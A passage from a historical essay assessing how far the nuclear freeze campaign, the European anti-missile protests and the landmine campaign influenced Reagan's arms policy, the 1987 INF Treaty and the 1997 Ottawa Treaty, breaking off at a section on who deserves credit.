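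The freeze campaign had little visible effect on Reagan's opening offer. He asked for the deepest cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest, and many observers thought he wanted a stalemate. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested calling the talks STALL. Reagan did make one concrete concession that May, pledging not to undercut SALT II, a treaty he had opposed, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

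On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its freeze debate, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against missiles. He said it might make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Angela Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, argues that he was partly trying to take over the movement's language. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended missile defence to him the previous July as an effective reply to supporters of a freeze. But Reagan had been interested in missile defence before the campaign existed, so the freeze explains the timing and wording of the speech better than the idea itself. If the campaign helped to produce SDI, it contributed to a programme that its members opposed and that later became an obstacle to arms control. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a sweeping deal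 on nuclear weapons but could not agree on limits to SDI.

Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984 went further than the earlier changes of tone. He spoke of the two countries' common interest in avoiding war and said that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". He ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, who take shelter with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talk about their children. Reagan had written this ending himself, but it bewildered a member of his staff, who asked who had written it.

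Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist who drafted most of the speech, insisted he had meant it as a real signal to Moscow. When he joined the White House staff some months earlier, colleagues had told him that the president had decided it was time to negotiate. Several things besides protest could explain that decision. American rearmament was well under way, and the first new American missiles had reached Europe. Reagan had also seen alarming evidence of how a war might start, including Soviet anxiety over a NATO exercise in November 1983. The speech had no immediate result. Soviet negotiators had left the talks at the end of 1983, partly over the missiles in Europe, and did not return until March 1985.

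### The case against the campaign

The United States never adopted a freeze. It went on to deploy the MX, the B-1 bomber and thousands of cruise missiles, and to develop the Trident II, a more accurate submarine missile. *Power and Peril in Reagan’s Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) explains that the State Department's recently published records for 1985 to 1988 still centre on SDI and the modernisation of strategic weapons. In November 1984 Reagan won 49 states and 59 per cent of the vote against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

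The campaign was already shrinking. In 1984 it began asking Congress to cut off money for testing and deploying particular weapons, and lost members who had been happy to vote for a general resolution. News coverage fell sharply after 1983, and SDI was hard to organise against because it was still only research. Gallup asked about the freeze for the last time in September 1984. Three years later the campaign merged with SANE, which had campaigned against fallout in the 1950s.

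Conservatives add that the campaign was wrong about how to get an agreement. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush said in 1992, and he credited "peace through strength" instead. They argue that the Soviet Union accepted reductions because it could not keep up, and that a freeze in 1982 would have removed its reason to bargain. This is plausible for the INF Treaty of 1987, in which both sides gave up their intermediate-range missiles, since a freeze would have left the United States with none to trade. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that American military power had forced them to negotiate.

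Reagan's landslide in 1984 is also weaker evidence against the freeze campaign's influence than it appears. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, told Wittner that the campaign regarded fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" and thought that summer that Mondale was close enough to catch Reagan. Reagan adjusted his speeches, and in September he received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House, days after Mondale had attacked him for never meeting a Soviet leader. The landslide suggests that Reagan's strategists overestimated the danger, but their fear could still have influenced him, and he may have reduced the danger himself by easing public anxiety.

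### Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons

Several historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, argue that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and needed no movement to persuade him. His private behaviour is good evidence for this. In the autumn of 1983 he startled Shultz by suggesting that he might visit the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev published a plan for abolition in January 1986, Reagan welcomed it over the objections of his own officials.

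Maar replies that Reagan left most nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. A long-held conviction also cannot explain why Reagan's public language changed in the spring of 1982, when Clark and others were writing memoranda about the freeze. Even when Reagan told Shultz that he might go to Andropov, he set a political condition, that "arms control remains an issue".

Protest, however, cannot explain why Reagan went so far as to propose abolishing nuclear weapons. The campaign was asking for a halt, and he could have satisfied most voters with moderate proposals and a friendlier tone. His advisers did not want him to propose abolition. Most likely, the movement made it politically damaging for Reagan to leave arms control to officials who did not want it, and his own beliefs shaped what he did once he took charge. This fits Knopf's suggestion that the freeze campaign brought out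 anti-nuclear views Reagan already held.

Wittner goes further and claims that the movement and Gorbachev together "boxed in" Reagan and Bush, and that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. At a Wilson Center event, Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, broadly accepted Wittner's argument but disagreed on important points. The timing weakens the claim, because the superpowers reached no nuclear arms agreement while the American campaign was at its height, and serious progress began only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

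### From START I to the end of New START

Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991, nine years after the talks opened. Under the treaty's counting rules, each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads and agreed to cut them to 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The treaty gave each country extensive rights to inspect the other's bases. It let both sides keep building new models within the limits, which made it closer to Reagan's 1982 offer than to Forsberg's proposed freeze.

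The disarmament movement may have helped to start arms control talks, but most of the cuts in nuclear arsenals came after the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, when neither Washington nor Moscow needed so many weapons and the mass protests were long over. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, gives the movement more credit, saying it started the negotiations that cut arsenals by more than 80 per cent.

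START I expired in December 2009. Its last successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In June 2025, a public appeal on the website of the Arms Control Association (2025) revived Forsberg's demand by calling on nuclear-armed states for "a mutual and verifiable halt" to new weapons. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

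## The European missile protests and the 1987 INF Treaty

While Americans campaigned for a nuclear freeze, millions of Western Europeans protested against NATO's plan to base American missiles in their countries from late 1983. The protests did not stop the deployment. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated those missiles and the Soviet ones that NATO had wanted to match.

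### The missiles and NATO's 1979 decision

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a ballistic missile on a mobile launcher. Its range of about 5,000 kilometres meant it could hit any country in Western Europe but not the mainland United States. Each missile carried three warheads that could strike separate targets to within about 300 metres. A Soviet party official later told interviewers that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had approved the missile without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories, according to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of essays by historians.

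In October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a speech in London that the superpowers were leaving intermediate-range missiles out of their arms talks. NATO planned to answer an attack in steps, with weapons suited to each level of fighting, but it had nothing comparable to the Soviet SS-20. If the Soviet Union used SS-20s against Europe, an American president might have to reply with intercontinental weapons and risk a strike on American cities. Schmidt feared that a president would not do this and that Soviet leaders knew it.

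NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with its dual-track decision. It would deploy 572 new American missiles from late 1983, and in the meantime the United States would offer talks to limit such weapons on both sides. West Germany was to receive all 108 Pershing IIs, which were fast, accurate ballistic missiles. NATO's experts calculated that a Pershing II would take 15 to 20 minutes to reach its target. Soviet officials and many protesters said five to eight. The difference was largely the time Soviet sensors would need to confirm a launch, about ten minutes. The other 464 missiles were ground-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that flew low to avoid radar and needed two hours or more to reach the Soviet Union. NATO planned to divide these among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

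The threat to deploy the missiles was NATO's main bargaining tool. Protesters who demanded serious talks wanted something NATO had promised, but stopping the missiles unconditionally, as others demanded, would have removed its means of getting an agreement.

### The protests of 1981 to 1983

In West Germany, the movement began before NATO's decision. *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2012) traces it to the mid-1970s campaigns against nuclear power stations and to Protestant groups that had taken up disarmament. One of these groups, Living Without Armaments, collected about 25,000 signatures by 1983 for a pledge to live without the protection of weapons. German Christians also copied protests that the Inter-Church Peace Council had organised in the Netherlands. NATO's decision gave such groups a common target and a date.

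The largest rallies were in the autumns of 1981 and 1983. Attendance figures are rough, and organisers usually counted more people than the police did.

| Country | Autumn 1981 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 300,000 in Bonn | About 1 million in Bonn, Ulm, Hamburg and Berlin |
| Netherlands | 400,000 in Amsterdam | 550,000 in The Hague |
| Belgium | 200,000 in Brussels | 300,000 to 400,000 in Brussels |
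| Britain | 150,000 to 250,000 in London | 200,000 to 400,000 in London |

The crowd in The Hague was nearly 4 per cent of the Dutch population. The same share of the American population would have been about nine million people, while about one million came to the Central Park rally in 1982. Support also extended well beyond the marchers. In surveys during the 1980s, 2.7 per cent of West German adults called themselves active in the peace movement, and another 45 per cent said they might become active.

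In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew rapidly after nearly two decades of decline. From September 1981, women camped outside the air base at Greenham Common, where the first cruise missiles in Britain were to be based. About 30,000 women linked hands around the base in December 1982.

The protests changed parties more than governments. Much of Schmidt's Social Democratic Party turned against his missile policy. The small Free Democratic Party, whose main quarrel with him was about the budget, brought him down in October 1982 by changing sides, though the historian Stephan Kieninger attributes his fall to the revolt in his own party. His Christian Democratic successor, Helmut Kohl, promised Reagan to deploy the missiles "even if I have to do it all by myself", and won the election of March 1983. The Greens, a new party close to the movement, entered parliament at the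 same election. In November the Social Democrats voted overwhelmingly against the missiles, and a few days later parliament approved them by 286 votes to 226.

Britain's Labour Party promised to get rid of the country's nuclear weapons and refuse the cruise missiles. In the June 1983 general election it won 28 per cent of the vote, its worst result in decades, though the Falklands War and a split in the party had also damaged it.

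The movement had more effect where coalitions were weak. The Dutch government, unsure of a parliamentary majority for the missiles, delayed its decision until November 1985. It then agreed to host them, but the treaty was signed before any arrived. Belgium hesitated until March 1985 and received only 16 of its 48 planned missiles. In Denmark, which was not due to host any, parliamentary pressure led the government to attach so many reservations to NATO statements that people called its approach "footnote policy".

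### How Reagan came to propose zero

Under pressure from Schmidt, Reagan had agreed in the spring of 1981 to negotiate, but his officials disagreed about what to propose. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control, wanted to offer to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles in Europe and Asia. People called this the zero option. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that it was not negotiable and would look like propaganda. According to The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*, Haig told a National Security Council meeting that year, "We wouldn't want a zero option even if we could have it."

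Perle's superior, Caspar Weinberger, hesitated over the zero option because he wanted the missiles in Europe and, as Perle recalled, "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". He agreed to it once he concluded that they would not. Under the proposal, Moscow would destroy hundreds of working missiles in exchange for the cancellation of American ones that were still two years from deployment. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew at first hand that some of the proposal's designers had wanted Moscow to refuse it so that deployment could go ahead. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* points out that the presidential directive setting out the policy gave negotiators no fallback position. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher later admitted supporting the zero option in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it.

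Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, in a speech timed to reach European audiences. He later wrote that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands of people were protesting. His aide Michael Deaver called it "our response to the antinuke people", according to The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*. On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken the idea from the movement's banners, which read "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20".

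Most of this evidence is later recollection. It is more credible than usual because officials gained little by admitting that they had borrowed from protesters or had hoped for a Soviet refusal. But the idea did not come only from the protesters' banners, since the West German government had also been urging a zero option on Washington, partly to calm Schmidt's own party. Perle then used the idea for nearly the opposite of the protesters' purpose. This fits the route Knopf describes for ideas, because the proposal helped Perle in his dispute with Haig.

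Some historians think Reagan was sincere about the offer, and he may well have been, although his advisers expected it to fail. Beth Fischer, in the collection edited by Gassert and colleagues, argues that the offer was consistent with his dislike of nuclear weapons and that he saw rearmament as a way to get Moscow to negotiate.

For a time the protests pushed Washington away from the zero option. European governments were "scared to death" of their publics, according to Kenneth Adelman, who directed the American arms control agency from 1983, and some governments wanted a compromise that might succeed before the missiles arrived. In July 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, worked out an informal deal with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would be allowed 75 launchers in Europe. That meant 300 warheads for the United States, whose cruise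 missile launchers each held four single-warhead missiles, and 225 for the Soviet Union, whose SS-20s each carried three warheads. In return, the United States would give up the Pershing II. Moscow rejected the deal in September.

That December George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, warned Reagan that the allies could not withstand the political pressure against the missiles unless Washington offered reasonable terms. In March 1983 Reagan proposed equal numbers of warheads, anywhere between 50 and 450 on each side, with zero as the eventual goal. Shultz's warning is good evidence that pressure from the protests reached Reagan through allied governments, because he gave it privately during the talks.

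### Deployment and the Soviet walkout

The Soviet Union rejected that offer too. In early 1982 it had suggested a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft on each side in Europe, with British and French weapons counted towards the Western total. Kieninger argues that Moscow was waiting to see whether public opposition would stop the American missiles. If so, the protests made an early agreement less likely, because Soviet leaders had no reason to make concessions when Western voters might block the missiles anyway.

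The Soviet government also tried to encourage the opposition. The historian Gerhard Wettig argues from Soviet archives that Moscow gave detailed instructions to West German communist groups and, through them, steered the Krefeld Appeal, a petition against the missiles. Nehring and Ziemann accept his documents but reject the conclusion that Moscow controlled the movement. Almost 700 organisations supported the 1981 rally in Bonn, and only a minority had links to the German Communist Party. Prominent Greens such as Petra Kelly resisted the communists' attempts to recruit them and protested against Soviet weapons as well. Moscow had been trying to influence West German politics since 1949, so its efforts cannot explain why a mass movement appeared around 1980.

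Still, communists took part openly, and many other activists chose to work with them. Nehring and Ziemann think communist influence was greater in Britain, where it helped keep most of CND from seeking contact with independent peace groups in Eastern Europe. Kaldor and the historian E. P. Thompson did seek such contact, and in 1980 they helped found European Nuclear Disarmament, which tried to build a movement against both blocs. But many Polish dissidents distrusted a Western campaign for "peace" because their own government used the word so often.

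The first cruise missiles reached Britain in mid-November 1983. The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany on 23 November, the day after the parliamentary vote, and the Soviet delegation left the INF talks in Geneva. Moscow then deployed more nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The protesters had failed to keep the new NATO missiles out, which was their main demand.

In the spring of 1987, the German journalist Josef Joffe published *Peace and Populism: Why the European Anti-Nuclear Movement Failed* in *International Security*. He pointed out that the movement had changed neither the decision to deploy the missiles nor the governments that carried it out. Many Europeans told pollsters they disliked the missiles, but few cared enough to vote on the issue. Parties that supported deployment won in West Germany and Britain in 1983, and the governing coalitions survived elections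 in Belgium in 1985 and the Netherlands in 1986. In Knopf's terms, opposition was widespread but not salient enough for electoral pressure to work.

Joffe was right about the deployment, but before the end of the year the superpowers had agreed to remove the missiles. Some writers on the left thought this did not restore the movement's reputation. In *After Exterminism*, Bromley and Rosenberg point out that the withdrawal followed the protesters' political defeat in every country concerned, and that the Soviet Union initiated it, although the movement had directed its efforts mainly at NATO governments.

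### Gorbachev separates the missiles from space defence

In January 1986, ten months after coming to power, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage included removing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan, and some of those involved reasoned much as Perle's colleagues had in 1981. They expected the United States to refuse, and believed that if it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces.

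At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev stopped insisting that British and French weapons should count and accepted zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but only as part of a package that also limited SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called this linkage "a major step backward".

The Soviet position changed in February 1987. Early that month, a delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, including former US secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow and told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, that there would be no progress unless he dropped the package. In mid-February, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, gave similar advice at an international disarmament conference in Moscow.

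On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum in favour of separating the missiles from the other issues. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev argued that the American right was strong and that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that paid for a rebel war in Nicaragua, had weakened Reagan. He concluded that the Soviet Union needed a bold offer to get any treaty before Reagan left office. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would hurt its image in Europe, and that a new initiative would limit the damage.

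The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, met on 26 February, the day testing resumed. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, although he thought it "a step backwards", according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the offer would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world", and he announced it two days later.

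Washington could not easily withdraw the zero option, even though some officials had chosen it because they expected Moscow to reject it. The administration had publicly defended the proposal throughout the deployment crisis, and Shultz thought that abandoning it would be "political dynamite".

In April, Gorbachev agreed to include shorter-range missiles as well, among them the new SS-23. The Soviet Union said the SS-23 had a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre minimum. His generals were furious, and the defence minister called the concession a "state crime". Their case was weaker than it looked, since an internal paper from that October shows that the SS-23 could fly up to 600 kilometres. In May, a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister. In July, Gorbachev also gave up the missiles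 in Soviet Asia.

### Why agreement came in 1987

Many Western officials credit NATO's firmness for the treaty. Shultz called the deployment "the Pershing moment" and considered it a turning point in the Cold War. Gorbachev's words support this view. In a private meeting on 4 October 1986, while the Soviet side was preparing for Reykjavik, he described the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple". He clearly wanted to be rid of it, and his predecessors had turned down the same exchange when the American missiles were only planned.

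The American missiles had been in Europe for more than three years before Gorbachev made his offer, and the Soviets had first responded to them by walking out of the arms talks. Yakovlev made no argument from Soviet security in his memorandum. Deployment therefore better explains why Moscow was willing to make concessions to have the missiles removed than why it decided to do so in 1987.

Gorbachev's aims explain the timing better. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs". Chernyaev thought Gorbachev believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed, and wanted to free the country from the burden of the arms race. The SS-23 concession is further evidence, because Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting with Shultz until they had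 agreed to it.

Economic strain is a less convincing explanation for this treaty. The missiles made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the superpowers' nuclear weapons, Moscow had already paid for them, and the SS-23s were expensive to destroy. The Soviet economy had also been in trouble for years under leaders who refused such a deal. Gorbachev hoped to save more by cutting strategic and conventional forces, and he regarded the INF Treaty as a first step towards those cuts. His aims also do not explain the treaty's terms, since he accepted a formula that Washington had proposed in 1981.

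Reagan also had to accept his own proposal when the Soviets offered it back. In February 1986 he wrote in his diary that some advisers wanted to call Gorbachev's abolition plan a publicity stunt, and added, "I said no." In September 1987, Weinberger wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him, according to the National Security Archive. A more conventional president might have avoided the treaty, since Kissinger, Richard Nixon and many other experts thought it would weaken the American commitment to defend Europe.

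Yet Reagan had held these convictions for years without getting a treaty. By early 1987 he also urgently needed a success to offset Iran-Contra. Ronald Granieri, another contributor to the volume by Gassert and colleagues, concludes that Reagan's principles and the politics of the moment both contributed, which seems right.

The protest movement's influence is easiest to trace through West Germany. In the summer of 1987, one of the last obstacles to the treaty was 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to the West German air force but carried American warheads. Moscow insisted that they be eliminated. In May, Kohl had told parliament that they were not part of the talks, but on 26 August he promised to scrap them if the superpowers carried out their treaty. Philipp Gassert argues that Kohl was giving in to public opinion. About 60 per cent of West Germans wanted to abolish intermediate-range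 missiles altogether, Kohl's party had just lost votes in two state elections, and activists were planning blockades of the Pershing IA bases. According to Gassert, the prospect of another autumn of protest like that of 1983 made Kohl reconsider.

The objection to crediting the protests is that the movement had been shrinking since 1983, and German opinion had changed largely because Gorbachev made the Soviet Union less frightening. Kohl also had diplomatic reasons to yield. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, was due to visit Bonn in September, and Moscow might have stopped the visit if Kohl had refused. The protests had probably made West Germans readier to believe Gorbachev, so it is hard to separate their effect from his.

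Western activists also had direct contacts with people around Gorbachev. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, von Hippel (2026), an American physicist who took part, describes two examples. In July 1986 Gorbachev's science adviser Evgeny Velikhov let an American environmental group set up earthquake sensors around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which showed that Moscow might accept foreign inspection. The following February, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, visited Sakharov at home the night before his conference speech. Stone predicted that SDI would collapse under its own weight. The KGB recorded the conversation and had it translated for Gorbachev.

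Wittner goes further in the Boston Review and says Gorbachev separated the missiles from SDI in response to activists' advice. The record only partly supports this. Kissinger's delegation had offered the same advice, and Yakovlev wrote his memorandum to analyze that visit. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, who have studied the Soviet documents, conclude that people other than Sakharov were decisive. Velikhov and another Soviet physicist, Roald Sagdeev, had already been telling Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI. The activists who reached him were a few scientists, whose influence did not depend directly on the size of any march.

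Gorbachev's remark about public opinion is stronger evidence for the wider movement's influence. At the same meeting, Shevardnadze said that the Soviet Union had to restore Europeans' trust after resuming its tests. Soviet leaders had more reason to care about European opinion because millions of people had shown that nuclear weapons mattered to them. But in February 1987 they were responding mainly to the harm they expected their own tests to do to that trust, not to any current protest.

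Protest probably had more effect on the treaty's terms than on its timing. Without the marches of 1981, Washington would have had much less reason to propose zero missiles on both sides, and might have begun with equal limits, which some of Haig's officials preferred. But if the marchers had stopped the deployment, Moscow would have had little reason to give up the SS-20. The missiles' opponents, like those of the Safeguard missile defence system, helped bring about an agreement partly because they did not win outright.

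### The treaty and its end

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the State Department history *Milestones*, it was the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons instead of limiting future ones. Both countries finished destroying the missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991.

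| Missiles destroyed | 1,000 to 5,500 km | 500 to 1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889, including 654 SS-20s | 957, including 239 SS-23s | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles) | 169 Pershing IAs | 846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

Soviet negotiators accepted more intrusive inspections than those Khrushchev had refused in 1963. Each country could visit the other's missile bases at short notice and keep a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. These inspections continued until 2001. But the treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, which worried Scandinavian governments. It also let both sides remove the warheads before destroying the missiles, and the United States planned to reuse the Pershing II warheads in bombs.

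More than 80 per cent of Americans approved of the treaty, and the Senate gave its consent in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a new land-based cruise missile, and Russia began to deploy it in 2017. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. His administration also wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned ranges. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

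*The Nation* urged activists to defend the INF Treaty as the peace movement's achievement, but no movement on the scale of the 1980s appeared. Gassert and colleagues describe the public outcry as short-lived. Europeans were paying more attention to climate change, migration and wars in the Middle East, and few seemed to fear that the missiles would return.

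## The landmine campaign, the Ottawa Treaty and later bans built on its model

The mass marches against nuclear weapons had ended by the time the superpowers finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles in 1991. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the next campaign to be widely credited with an arms control treaty, never drew crowds of that size. It was a network of aid, medical and human rights organisations that collected evidence of what mines did to people and looked for governments willing to act on it. Five years after its launch, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

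### Evidence from hospitals and minefields

A typical anti-personnel mine has a plastic case and fits in one hand. It lies just below the surface of the ground and explodes when someone steps on it. Armies lay mines to protect their positions and slow an attack, but a mine can stay dangerous for decades and injures a farmer as readily as a soldier. In the early 1990s the United Nations estimated that a mine could cost as little as $3 to make and between $300 and $1,000 to remove.

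The campaign's founders knew about mines from their own work. In 1991 Physicians for Human Rights and a branch of Human Rights Watch reported that about one in every 236 Cambodians had lost a limb to a mine. That same year, two surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described 757 mine patients in the *British Medical Journal*. The blast from a buried mine drives soil, clothing and bone fragments up into the leg, so surgeons often have to amputate well above the visible wound.

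These two human rights groups joined Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation to launch the campaign in October 1992, according to the Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. Handicap International fitted artificial limbs, and the Mines Advisory Group cleared minefields. The veterans' foundation hired Jody Williams, an American activist, as coordinator. Members agreed on one demand, a ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, but each campaigned in its own way. By 1997 the network had more than 1,000 member organisations in about 60 countries.

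In February 1994 the president of the ICRC also called for a ban. The ICRC depends on the trust of governments and armies and rarely asks them to abolish a weapon they are using. Its support made the demand harder to dismiss as pacifism.

Some of the campaign's numbers were less reliable than its medical evidence. The Norwegian Nobel Committee repeated a common estimate that more than 100 million mines were in the ground, but in 1998 the US State Department reduced its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million. HI (2021), formerly Handicap International, writes that mines killed 26,000 people a year in the 1980s and 1990s, but most accounts give that figure for deaths and injuries combined. These errors probably did the campaign little harm, because nobody disputed that mines were injuring thousands of civilians a year.

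### How campaigners changed the argument

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a 1998 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Richard Price argues that campaigners taught governments to see mines as a humanitarian problem, on which surgeons and aid workers had as much authority as generals. Officials had previously treated mines as an ordinary weapon that armies sometimes used carelessly. Price's account differs from most theories of security, which assume that governments decide for themselves which weapons they need.

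Campaigners argued for the ban partly by connecting it to rules that governments already accepted, a technique Price calls grafting. The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and campaigners argued that mines cannot do this because the victim sets them off. They also argued that mines deserved the same stigma as poison gas, which most governments already regarded as illegitimate even when it was militarily useful.

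The campaign also shifted the burden of proof to governments by asking each one to explain publicly why it still needed mines, and many struggled to answer. Normally, anyone who wants to abolish a standard weapon has to show why armies can do without it. In 1996 the ICRC published a retired British brigadier's study of 26 conflicts, which found that anti-personnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. That April, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, published an open letter urging President Bill Clinton to accept a ban.

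Finally, Price thinks governments copied one another. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and each country that followed made it more embarrassing for similar countries to hold out. But this explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one, that most of these governments had little use for mines. Persuasion seems to have worked best on governments that lost little by giving them up. India, Pakistan and both Koreas, which relied on mines along tense borders, did not sign the treaty.

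The campaign used some methods of mass protest. Supporters built pyramids of shoes in French cities to represent lost limbs, and in 1995 campaigners delivered about 1.7 million signatures to diplomats in Vienna. The Japanese petition against nuclear weapons in the 1950s had nearly 20 times as many signatures. There is little sign that politicians feared losing elections over mines the way Reagan's strategists had feared losing over nuclear war.

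Celebrity did more than crowds to draw public attention to landmines. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of the world's press, and a junior British defence minister reportedly called her a "loose cannon". Britain came out for a ban that May, just after the Labour Party won a general election with a landmine ban in its manifesto. The change of government explains the timing better than Diana's visit does. Her death on 31 August, the day before the final negotiations opened in Oslo, drew far more attention to the talks, but most of the governments taking part had already committed to a ban.

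### From the UN talks to Ottawa

The existing rules on mines came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The members met in Vienna in autumn 1995 to revise these rules but failed to agree. They adopted modest changes in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

The new rules required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery also had to destroy or disable themselves. At most 10 per cent could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. But armies could still lay long-lived mines by hand inside fenced and monitored areas, and governments could postpone some of the requirements for nine years.

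During these talks, campaigners began meeting diplomats from governments that wanted to go further. Canada hosted a conference for them in October 1996. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 50 states and 24 observers attended. At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a finished treaty. He had not cleared this with most delegations, and several allied governments were annoyed. But the invitation set a deadline, and any government that stayed away would have to explain why.

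Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty, and governments worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Governments had to sign a declaration supporting a total ban before they could take full part in the last round, in Oslo, and about 90 did. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text. Campaigners attended and could speak.

The United States joined late, in August 1997, and asked to keep its mines in Korea and to exempt the anti-personnel mines it packaged with anti-tank mines. It also wanted the option to delay the ban's main obligations and a right to withdraw in wartime. The campaign's slogan was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", and its members lobbied delegations to reject the American proposals. The United States withdrew them on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

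The treaty bans anti-personnel mines completely, as the campaign had demanded. It defines them as mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The definition excludes anti-tank mines and devices that a soldier sets off by remote control. Each member must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear them.

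In October 1997 the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to the campaign and Williams. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It took effect on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications.

### What the consensus rule would have cost

A strong text is very hard to agree by consensus. Suppose that 50 governments are negotiating and that each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a total ban. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 accept is

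0.95^50,

or about 8 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, the ban would be almost certain to pass. In reality, governments do not refuse at random. The objectors are usually the ones that rely most on the weapon, so a forum that includes them and gives each a veto will tend to produce rules they can already live with.

Consensus talks can also produce strong rules. At the same Vienna conference in 1995, the members of the CCW agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China later joined that ban. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had campaigned for it, but the Pentagon had also just decided that it could do without such weapons. The consensus rule blocked a landmine ban because several large armies still wanted mines.

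Leaving the forum meant that the United States, Russia and China, which held many of the world's mines, stayed outside the treaty. All three are bound by a weaker agreement, the revised CCW rules of 1996, but it did not stop Russia from laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Accepting the American exceptions would have weakened the treaty for everyone and added only one member, since they would not have brought in Russia or China.

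### Who deserves the credit

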